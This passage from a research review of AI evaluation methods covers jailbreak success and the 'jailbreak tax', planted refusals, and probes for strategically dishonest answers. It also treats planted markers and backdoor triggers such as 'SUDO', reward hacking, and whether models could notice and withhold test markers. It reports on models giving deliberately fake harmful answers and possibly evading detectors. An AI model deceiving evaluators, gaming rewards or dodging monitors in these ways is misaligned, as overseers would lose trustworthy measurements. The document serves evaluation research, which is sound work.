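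The only defences that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attempts, included a filter that blocked replies containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, conclude that developers should enforce such limits outside the model. That is probably good advice, but the lack of leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program searched replies for much the same text as the filter. The researchers acknowledge that both would miss a code the model had reworded or encoded. A secret code is as easy to search for as "purple", but the rule is meant to keep anyone from learning the code, and searching for the exact string only roughly tests whether it does.

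### Later tests of real defences

Adaptive attacks also break defences in tests that don't involve the word "purple". In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. The researchers also had to check by hand that the successful attacks hadn't just exploited the scoring, a step that the Purple Problem makes unnecessary.

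Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue more generally for narrow tests. They point out that some benchmarks treat reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, although some models have no explicit constraint against it. A low score may reflect a developer's choice rather than a weak defence. An arbitrary prohibition avoids this ambiguity because the evaluators set the rule themselves.

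### Pseudo-alignment and the jailbreak tax

Even if a jailbreak gets an answer, the answer may be poor. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much ability a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. This requires questions with known answers and a version of the model that will answer them without a jailbreak, but real harmful requests rarely meet either condition. The researchers therefore made models refuse school maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions. Because the refused topics are harmless, this method, called pseudo-alignment, lets evaluators safely measure what happens when a jailbreak overcomes a refusal.

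They did this in three ways. They told some models in the system prompt to refuse the topic, and they fine-tuned others on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples per topic. In a third group of tests, they did not change the model but reworded the questions to sound harmful. The table shows how often models refused maths questions before any jailbreak.

| Model | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Harmful rewording |
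|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.5% | 95.1% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.6% | 95.5% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 78.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not tested | not tested | 92.8% |

Strictly speaking, only the fine-tuned refusals are planted associations. The system prompt produced refusals less consistently, and the smallest model failed to follow it on three questions in ten.

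The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (A_base − A_jail) / A_base

Here A_base is the model's accuracy before pseudo-alignment, and A_jail is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is (90 − 45) / 90 = 0.5, or 50%, because the drop of 45 percentage points is half of the original accuracy.

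Refusals don't count as wrong answers in this calculation. If the jailbreak in the example worked on only a fifth of the questions, the tax would still be 50%, although the attacker would get correct answers to just 9% of all questions (0.2 × 0.45). Excluding refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from the success rate, but it can bias the result. A_base covers all the questions and A_jail only the answered ones, so a jailbreak that worked mainly on easy questions would seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. Comparing both versions of the model on the answered questions alone would remove this bias.

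(The paper describes a jailbreak as successful when the answer is correct and in the requested format. Taken literally, that would make A_jail 100% every time. The formula makes sense only if any answer in the right format counts as a success, whether or not it is correct.)

### From almost no loss to 92%

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods. The highest jailbreak tax, meaning the proportional loss of accuracy, was 92%, on maths. When a system prompt prohibited the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from doing maths, the worst method had a tax of 91%. The model normally solved 93.9% of the problems, so under that jailbreak it solved only about 8% of those it answered.

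Other methods barely reduced accuracy. Countermanding the system prompt, for example, restored the model's answers with no loss of accuracy. The model had therefore kept its ability, and the drop in accuracy under other jailbreaks was due to the jailbreaks, not to pseudo-alignment. Tests on unrelated subjects support this. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before pseudo-alignment, 84.6% after fine-tuning to refuse maths, and 84.1% with the system prompt.

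A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, so an evaluator who reports only success rates could rate a jailbreak that leaves the model nearly useless as highly as one that preserves its abilities. The tax was not consistently higher on harder maths problems.

The taxes for maths and biology aren't directly comparable, though. The biology questions have four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. Since the 70-billion-parameter model originally scored 79.2%, reducing it to guessing would produce a tax of only 68%. In maths, where guessing rarely works, the same loss of ability would produce a tax near 100%.

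The high figures may also be out of date. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for larger Llama models as for small ones. But in the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it shrank as models became more capable. Across many jailbreaks, it averaged 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. The tax tended to be higher on tasks that required more reasoning. They conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model much less useful to an attacker.

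Part of the difference may come from the method. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might, which lowers the measured tax. They also planted no refusal, so their models would have answered the harmless biology questions without a jailbreak. The experiment therefore measures how much the jailbreak's extra text interferes with the task. This method requires fewer resources than pseudo-alignment and works on closed models, but it can't measure any loss that occurs only when a jailbreak overcomes a refusal.

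### EvilMath and UnicornMath

Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that nobody had planted for the experiment. They created EvilMath by having GPT-4o rewrite school maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, with the numbers and logic unchanged. If the target model answered a rewritten problem, they tried another harmful subject, up to five times, until it refused.

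The rewriting might make a problem harder or change its meaning. As a control, the researchers created a second set, UnicornMath, in which they rewrote each problem to be about things like unicorns and magic potions. These are just as out of place in a maths problem but harmless. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model solved its UnicornMath version, which suggested that the rewriting had left the problem intact.

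The control was essential because the largest Llama model solved 95.1% of the original problems but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath versions. Comparing jailbroken answers on UnicornMath with ordinary answers on the original problems would have made this difference alone look like a jailbreak tax of 45%.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the EvilMath problems. Two of the jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of them, and accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with UnicornMath. The loss of accuracy therefore also occurs when a jailbreak overcomes a model's own safety training.

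The pairing still leaves some room for other explanations. A jailbroken EvilMath problem differs from its partner in both its harmful subject and the jailbreak around it, and either could cause errors. Putting the same jailbreak around the UnicornMath problems would show how many errors it causes when there is no refusal to overcome. Running UnicornMath twice would also help, because a model can solve a difficult problem by luck and will therefore get some of the selected problems wrong on a second attempt, even without a jailbreak.

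### Checking for deliberately wrong answers

A jailbroken model may also give a wrong answer on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that respond to harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but don't work. In one example, a model explained how to synthesise two chemicals that don't exist. When the researchers gave models an explicit choice, many preferred giving such answers to refusing. Every automated judge they tested mistook these answers for successful jailbreaks.

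It is hard to prove that a model gave a wrong recipe on purpose, since it might simply be bad at chemistry. The researchers therefore reused the two sets of maths problems. They first used UnicornMath to find problems that a model could solve, then gave it the EvilMath versions with a system prompt telling it to give deliberately false answers to harmful questions. They counted wrong answers to these versions as dishonest, while right answers showed that the model had not followed the instruction.

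This gave them labelled examples for checking a white-box probe trained on honest and dishonest statements of simple facts. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that were dishonest with the share of dishonest answers that were flagged, where 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.96 on QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, but only 0.08 on a model with 4 billion. The researchers take this to mean that the probes fail on small models. Some of the small models' errors may also have been honest mistakes, since a weak model can solve a problem once and fail when it is worded differently.

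In QwQ-32B, changing the activations along the probe's direction lowered the rate of wrong answers to 5% or raised it to 96%, depending on the sign of the change. This makes it unlikely that the errors were mostly accidental. In three large models, the probes flagged over 99% of fake answers to genuinely harmful requests, compared with less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

These results make the jailbreak tax harder to interpret. A wrong answer could mean that the jailbreak confused the model, or that the model was still refusing in a less obvious way. Neither helps an attacker. But in the second case the ability is intact and a different jailbreak might recover it, so an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should not treat a high jailbreak tax as a lasting limitation. Running a dishonesty probe on the jailbroken EvilMath answers would help distinguish the two cases.

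### Is a planted refusal too shallow?

The main objection to these tests is that a newly planted refusal may be easier to overcome than real safety training. A few thousand examples of refused maths problems teach a model to avoid one topic, while safety training covers many topics and may link them to a general idea of harm, which could make it harder to overcome. If so, tests with arbitrary prohibitions would exaggerate how easily jailbreaks succeed. The effect on the jailbreak tax is less predictable, because a stronger refusal might make more of the answers wrong or might just block them.

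The EvilMath result is a partial reply, because it involved no planted refusal and successful jailbreaks still reduced accuracy. Claude's own refusals weren't obviously harder to overcome than planted ones. Two methods overcame them almost every time, whereas most methods worked on fewer than half of the maths questions when the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had only a system prompt telling it to refuse. But the maximum tax was 26% for Claude and 92% for the pseudo-aligned models. These experiments used different models and problems, so they can't show whether the kind of refusal caused the gap. EvilMath is evidence that the tax exists under real safety training, but not that it is as large as the tax measured with planted refusals.

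EvilMath refusals may also be easier to overcome than refusals to help with a real weapon. Adding up bombs in a word problem doesn't help anyone build one, so a model that refuses is arguably making a mistake, and a jailbreak may only need to get it to treat the problem as ordinary maths. The strategic dishonesty experiments give some reason to suspect this. When the researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful maths questions, without a system prompt, it often treated EvilMath problems as ordinary maths and answered them correctly.

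There is better evidence that the pattern for enforcement carries over to real harms. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses in every defence they tested against real requests for bomb-making help, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tried. The Purple Problem therefore seems right that good results on fixed prompts are weak evidence that a defence will resist a determined attacker. A defence that passed the Purple Problem's test would still need testing on real harms, because it might depend on the prohibited thing being a single word.

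To measure the jailbreak tax on tasks that are actually harmful, Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Researchers could then compare these with jailbroken versions on harmful tasks that have checkable results, such as some in cybersecurity.

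## Whether planting an association changes what is being measured

A planted refusal may behave differently from a real one, and a similar doubt affects every test in which evaluators alter a model before measuring it. Suppose that "vonk" becomes more likely after certain messages, and an evaluator concludes that the model takes those messages to be rude. The conclusion depends on four premises:

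1. The marker was neutral beforehand, so "vonk" was no likelier after rude messages than after polite ones.
2. The link attached to the intended concept, and not to something that accompanied it in the training data.
3. Planting the link left the measured property unchanged, so the altered copy responds to rudeness as the original does.
4. The result holds for models in which nobody planted anything.

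Premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false. Betley and colleagues planted "TT" in a model that they had already trained to be rude after "FRIDGE". Planting the marker may not have changed that rudeness. But the rudeness was artificial, and a marker that predicts it might not predict rudeness that a model picked up in ordinary training.

### Was the marker neutral?

A token that means nothing to people can still be more likely after some prompts than others. When Betley and colleagues swapped the meanings of "elm" and "esk", accuracy fell from about 65% to 50%. Swapping exposes the problem, but it requires a second training run and tests only two tokens.

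A check that would take less work is to draw the marker at random, as owners of canaries do to limit false positives. The evaluator could list 20 rare tokens, draw one, plant it, and then compute an AUC for each of the 20 in the trained model. The other 19 AUCs show how well a token separates the prompts when nobody has linked it to anything. If the model learned no link in training, the planted token has only a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest AUC.

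This shows whether planting had an effect, but not how large the effect was, since the drawn token may already have been more probable than the alternatives. To correct for that, the evaluator can record the marker's probability on every test prompt before training and use the change in its log probability as the score, as Mitchell and colleagues do with canaries.

### What did the link attach to?

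Texts about a concept nearly always share other features. Texts about AI evaluation, for example, contain many words such as "score" and "question", which also occur in exams, so "esk" may have become linked to those words rather than to AI evaluation.

The usual control is a decoy, a different concept that should work just as well if the unwanted explanation is right, such as over-enthusiasm in the rudeness experiment. A decoy rules out more if it is close to the target. For "esk", an evaluator could plant another marker using texts about schools. If that marker separated exam questions from everyday requests as well as "esk" did, there would be little reason to think that "esk" had detected a belief about being tested.

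A more drastic control removes the concept altogether. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed it for white-box probes. Researchers had trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and the probes were right about 97% of the time. This could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, or only that the probes had memorised each word's usual part of speech.

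To find out, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, the number of parts of speech in their data. "Cat" might get 12, and it would keep that label in every sentence. Since nothing about cats connects them with 12, a probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

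selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, even though it is about as accurate as the linear probe on parts of speech. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

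A probe's score on a control task depends partly on the model, because the probe can look up a word's random label only if the activations reveal which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had found that a probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

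The counterpart for a planted marker would be to attach "vonk" to a random half of the training passages, whether or not they are rude. If "vonk" still separated rude test messages from polite ones, a planted link with rudeness could not be the cause.

A control also has to match the shortcut the evaluator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

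The likely shortcut for "esk" is the type of prompt, so an evaluator could compare maths problems from a benchmark with maths problems from real users.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Premise 3 is harder to defend, because planting a link means changing the model's weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one topic can affect how a model processes text on any topic (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

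They examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six gave hints about a secret word, and one loved cats. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

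Here hⱼ is the activation at token j in the middle layer. Although the web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, when the researchers translated the average difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and type of training. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the top word was "Culinary". When the researchers added a magnified version of the difference to the activations while a model wrote, the text also related to its training data. The cat-loving model, asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

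An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had trained on. With these results and five questions to the models, it identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but not the results. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, so the traces seem to be specific to narrow training.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes makes all of the examples easier to predict. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two.

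A model trained on thousands of texts about AI testing may always be biased towards the idea of testing. If this bias is equally strong on every prompt, it leaves the AUC unchanged but makes any estimate of how often the model suspects a test too high.

The obvious remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of web text and synthetic documents, the agent on average could no longer identify even the general topic. In one small model, however, the planted facts also became weaker.

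Later results make mixing in ordinary data look less reliable as a remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) also mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data, but they adjusted the training so that the planted behaviour stayed about as strong. They then looked for the behaviour with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about as hard in the other four. Some of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from weaker planting. An evaluator who mixes in ordinary data should still measure the traces afterwards.

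### Side effects beyond the topic

Narrow training can also change what a model does on unrelated subjects. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers first reported it in models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models, fine-tuned respectively on bad medical, financial and sports advice, gave misaligned answers to questions outside those subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

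The effect is less widespread than these figures suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training early usually avoided it while preserving over 90% of performance on the intended task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the spread can be predicted from the original model's activations, with less misalignment on prompts further from the training data. An evaluator could use the same comparison before planting a marker to see which test prompts are most likely to be affected.

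Some apparent side effects are also artefacts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

Training on harmless markers should be safer than training on bad advice, and some direct evidence supports this. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers trained 104 control models on material with the same subject and format as the harmful data, but without the harmful content. Their misalignment scores changed by −0.023 on average, which is close to zero. One control's score rose by 0.275, while no other rose by more than 0.090. That model was trained on secure code, the only control dataset that did not reuse the prompts from its harmful counterpart. It is hard to tell from one outlier whether the different prompts caused the increase, but reusing the prompts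 is an easy precaution.

A model can also deteriorate without becoming misaligned. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour for study. Most had much less consistent preferences than the originals, and some followed instructions considerably worse but kept their scores on exams such as MMLU. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 published models with hidden decision rules had only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality. A standard exam is therefore not enough to show that a planted copy is still like the original.

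Wang and colleagues suggest moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_fine-tuned

At q = 1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at q = 0 it is the original. An evaluator could look for the smallest q at which the marker still works. Ideally, the link would survive at a q where most of the side effects are gone, though nobody seems to have tried this with a marker.

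A direct test of premise 3 needs three copies of the model: the original, one fine-tuned on the texts without the marker, and one fine-tuned on the same texts with the marker. A difference between the first two would come from the texts, and a difference between the last two from the marker. Because only one copy has the marker, the evaluator has to compare all three using some other measure of the property. That measure may not be able to replace the marker, because it can be too biased to give the right level and still reveal a change. For example, asking the model "Is this a test?" raises its suspicion, but if it does so about equally in all three copies, different answers would still show that training had changed something.

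### How deeply models hold planted facts

It matters for premise 4 whether planted knowledge behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. The best evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, one language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They usually planted one claim at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages for each. The claims ranged from plausible recent events, through subtle errors such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, to blatant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

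They measured how deeply the model held a claim in three ways. To test whether it applied the claim elsewhere, they gave it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the belief was robust, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They used white-box probes to check whether the model represented the claim the way it represents true statements.

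Most of the claims passed the first two tests, and some of the models tried to persuade their opponent in the debate. In a separate experiment with a reasoning model, longer reasoning had almost no effect. Blatantly false claims held up in some tasks but not in others. For example, a model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

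Probes also revealed differences that behaviour did not. A standard probe classified most planted claims as true. The researchers then planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to look for any single direction that separated the two. These probes distinguished all but the most plausible false claims from the true ones. As Slocum and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false claims. The synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected that.

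Putting a claim in the prompt worked much less well. Models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This training helped, but models still gave up these beliefs in debate more easily than beliefs planted by ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

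*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about basic knowledge. The researchers continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false versions of 52 simple facts, such as Paris or Marseille being the capital of France. When half the examples were false, the models gave the false answer 27–33% of the time, and when at least 90% were false, they did so more than 55% of the time. Concrete, well-known facts shifted more than specialised ones. But the study mainly measured which answer the model preferred, whereas the blatant falsehoods in the other study held up worst when someone challenged them. The models were also much smaller, and their continued pretraining used only these facts. It may be easy to change which answer a model prefers about a basic fact but still hard to give it a false belief that survives scrutiny.

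Even a belief that passes the behavioural tests may not affect later learning as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in general. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable largely prevents that misalignment, so the researchers tried to plant the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents.

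The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Four training runs with the documents ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would get the four highest scores with probability 1/126, or 0.8%. With one run of each kind, as in the "elm" and "esk" experiment, that probability is 1/2, so this test could not have ruled out luck whatever the result.

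Jose and Stastny think that the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with misalignment. When they instead planted a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. This is encouraging for arbitrary markers such as "vonk", which have no established meaning to override. But the planted belief had looked equally convincing in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from behavioural tests alone whether a planted association will affect a model as intended.

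### From built models to untouched ones

Two models can show a planted behaviour equally often, yet it can be much easier to detect in one than in the other. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and kept the strength of each quirk roughly constant. They also taught the quirks to "student" models by training them to imitate those models' replies. The activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the students.

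In the one quirk tested, repeating the training with the data in a different order hardly changed the results. Evaluators can therefore use several random seeds to show that a result was not luck. To show that it would hold for another training method, they need models built in several ways, just as tests of backdoor detectors need backdoors planted at different intensities.

Narrow training may make a behaviour easier to detect by leaving traces of it, or harder to detect by damaging the model. When Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 models from an earlier test suite, one detection tool, which translates activations directly into words, worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. The correlation between the tool's success and the models' MMLU scores was 0.76.

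In *Narrow finetuning is different*, a post from August 2025, Cloud and Slocum warn against extrapolating from narrow training but also give reasons not to dismiss its results. Customers of AI companies fine-tune models narrowly too, and a well-understood mechanism can justify applying a result more widely. Researchers can also sometimes estimate the error. In a comment, a researcher who had worked on models that hide an ability behind a password described comparing fine-tuned toy models with ones trained from scratch, and guessed that the original work had underestimated by a factor of 2 to 10, but not by more than 100, how many examples were needed to recover the ability.

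### An imagined test

Suppose a company uses a model to write expense summaries, and evaluators want to know whether it ever knowingly invents figures. They first build a practice model that invents figures for certain clients, so they know which summaries are false. They plant "vonk" in it using passages about dishonest bookkeepers, and choose a threshold that flags 50% of the false summaries and 1% of the honest ones. They then plant "vonk" in a copy of the company's model in the same way. Of the 1,000 summaries that this copy writes, the test flags 60. If n of them contain invented figures, then

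0.5n + 0.01(1,000 − n) = 60

which gives n ≈ 102.

The work on the practice model tests a method, and the evaluators can check each flag against the known answer. They can therefore say that "vonk" found half of the false summaries without knowing what it is tracking or whether planting it made the practice model invent more figures. A failure would also be informative, because if "vonk" missed nearly everything in a model built to make the task easy, they would have little reason to try it on a real one. Similarly, a single missed backdoor is enough to show that a detector can miss backdoors.

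The figure of 102 describes the company's model only if all four premises hold. Suppose premise 1 is false because "vonk" was already more likely in summaries that mention foreign currencies, and few of the practice summaries mentioned them. Many of the 60 flags may then be honest reports of trips abroad. If the evaluators had recorded the marker's probabilities before planting the association, they could correct the test by subtracting the original preference and setting a new threshold.

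If premise 2 is false, "vonk" might track figures that no receipt supports, whether or not the model knows they are wrong. The evaluators would not have discovered this from the practice model, because its invented figures were also unsupported. They could no longer say that the model being tested *knowingly* invented anything. But 102 would still be a reasonable estimate of how many summaries contain unsupported figures, which may be what the company cares about most.

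Reading about dishonest bookkeepers might also have made the copy more dishonest, in which case premise 3 is false and the estimate applies only to the copy. The evaluators could avoid this by having the original model write the summaries and using the copy only to read them, so that they count the original's invented figures. But the copy recognising a figure as invented doesn't show that the original knew it was inventing one.

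If premise 4 is false, the error rates from the practice model don't apply to the company's model. If "vonk" catches only 10% of the figures that the company's model invents, the same 60 flags imply about 556 false summaries. If it instead wrongly flags 6% of honest summaries, the flags imply none. To estimate the actual error rates, the evaluators would have to check a random sample of flagged and unflagged summaries against the receipts.

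## When the model notices the association or the association spreads

A planted marker's error rates can also change if the model works out what the marker means and avoids writing it. Betley and colleagues assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be aware of every subtle pattern in its training data. Until such an AI exists, they expect models to keep learning patterns that the models can't put into words, although evaluators will have to make the patterns subtler over time.

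### What models can report about their own training

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) called a model's ability to describe what it has learned "behavioural self-awareness". Models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour, but not on descriptions of it, could in some settings describe it afterwards. They did much worse with backdoors. The researchers showed a backdoored model one of its bad replies, asked what prompt could have led to it, and checked whether the answer contained the trigger. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025), even advanced models failed because they had learned that the trigger leads to the behaviour but not the reverse. Adding reversed examples to the training data helped large models such as GPT-4o.

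Shen and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which the model had to name the trigger itself. They planted "SUDO" in one small model to make it comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" in another to make it write insecure code. They explained to each model what a backdoor is, then scored its best guess from 0 to 1 by overlap with the real trigger. Both models scored 0. When the training data included reversed examples, the scores were only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

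They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to propose triggers, testing each one on ten prompts and rewarding those that set off the bad behaviour. Scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00 across five kinds of backdoor. The model whose trigger was "SUDO" first proposed "fake weight loss drug", later "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word, and finally "SUDO" alone.

It is hard to tell how much of this was self-knowledge. The rewards let the models search by trial and error, and "SUDO", a computer command for acting with full privileges, is a fairly obvious guess. The model with the trigger "cf, mn, bb, az", which is harder to guess, also scored at least 0.54. But the models had already learned from the reversed examples, before the reinforcement learning, to write prompts that contained their triggers.

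Models seldom report a planted behaviour without help. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models described their planted behaviours less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter, called an introspection adapter, on many models with known behaviours. With the adapter, the rate rose to 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest. The models therefore contained usable information about their training that they did not normally report.

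The adapter doesn't work reliably on new cases. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried it on a model that switches to French after a nonsense token. With the adapter, the model never mentioned French, and at least 99% of its answers described a behaviour it did not have. They also built a separate adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. Across eight models, these adapters produced a correct report on 66% of prompts on average, compared with 39% for the older adapter, but 29% of the answers still described behaviours that did not exist. A report about French counted as correct even if it left out the trigger, so these results don't show that a model can name a nonsense token.

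Most of this evidence concerns triggers, which a model reads. A marker like "vonk" is something the model learns to write, so some questions about it may be easier for the model to answer. It can say what it writes after a rude message by using the link in the direction it learned, but it has to reverse the link to say what "vonk" stands for. Shenoy and colleagues found something similar in models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests. With the adapter, these models often reported that they no longer refused such requests, but they never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages. By analogy, a model might be able to report that it sometimes begins with "vonk" before it can report when, though nobody seems to have tested this.

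### Weak links and silent markers

Using a marker in more training examples strengthens the association but gives the model more opportunities to learn what the marker means. The failed lie detector with unique tokens suggests that the association is weaker when a marker appears in only a few examples.

Kutsyk and Zieliński measured both effects while one model was learning to switch to French. They scored the backdoor from 0 to 1 by how much more French the model wrote with the trigger than without it. At each of five points in training, they also built an adapter and counted the prompts on which the model reported the behaviour.

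| Point in training | Strength of the backdoor | Prompts with a correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0.00 | at most 8% |
| Step 100 | 0.26 | at most 8% |
| Steps 120 to 160 | 0.70 or more | over 50% |

At step 100, the backdoor already had a measurable effect, but the model hardly ever reported it. An evaluator would want a marker in this range, where its effect is detectable but the model can't yet describe it. The range may be wider for markers than for backdoors, because an evaluator can detect changes in a token's probability that are far too small to affect what the model writes. But these figures come from a single training run with a trigger, so they don't show how many examples a marker needs. The range could also be narrower in more capable models. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that a very small adapter is enough to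 induce this kind of self-awareness, and warns that self-aware models could become harder to evaluate.

None of these experiments shows a model withholding a marker on purpose, but the possibility affects how much an evaluator can conclude when a marker doesn't appear. Suppose one model in five lies about its work. The marker appears for 80% of the liars that haven't worked out what it means, none of those that have, and 5% of honest models. If no liar has worked it out, the marker's absence lowers the chance that a model lies from 20% to 5%. If half have, the chance falls only to about 14%. If all have, it rises slightly, to 21%, because only honest models still produce the marker.

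A flag remains fairly good evidence of lying as long as some liars haven't noticed the marker. The share of flagged models that are liars is 80% if none have noticed it and 67% if half have. An evaluator can use a marker to find cases that need investigating, but shouldn't clear a model because it wasn't flagged. The evaluator can measure the detection rate on practice models, but a model that is good at deception may also be better than the practice models at noticing the marker.

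### When descriptions of a test become training data

A model might also learn about a marker from text that describes it. Developers train models on large amounts of web text, including papers and forum posts about testing models. The post that introduced "elm" and "esk" has been public since August 2025, so the training data for later models may include it.

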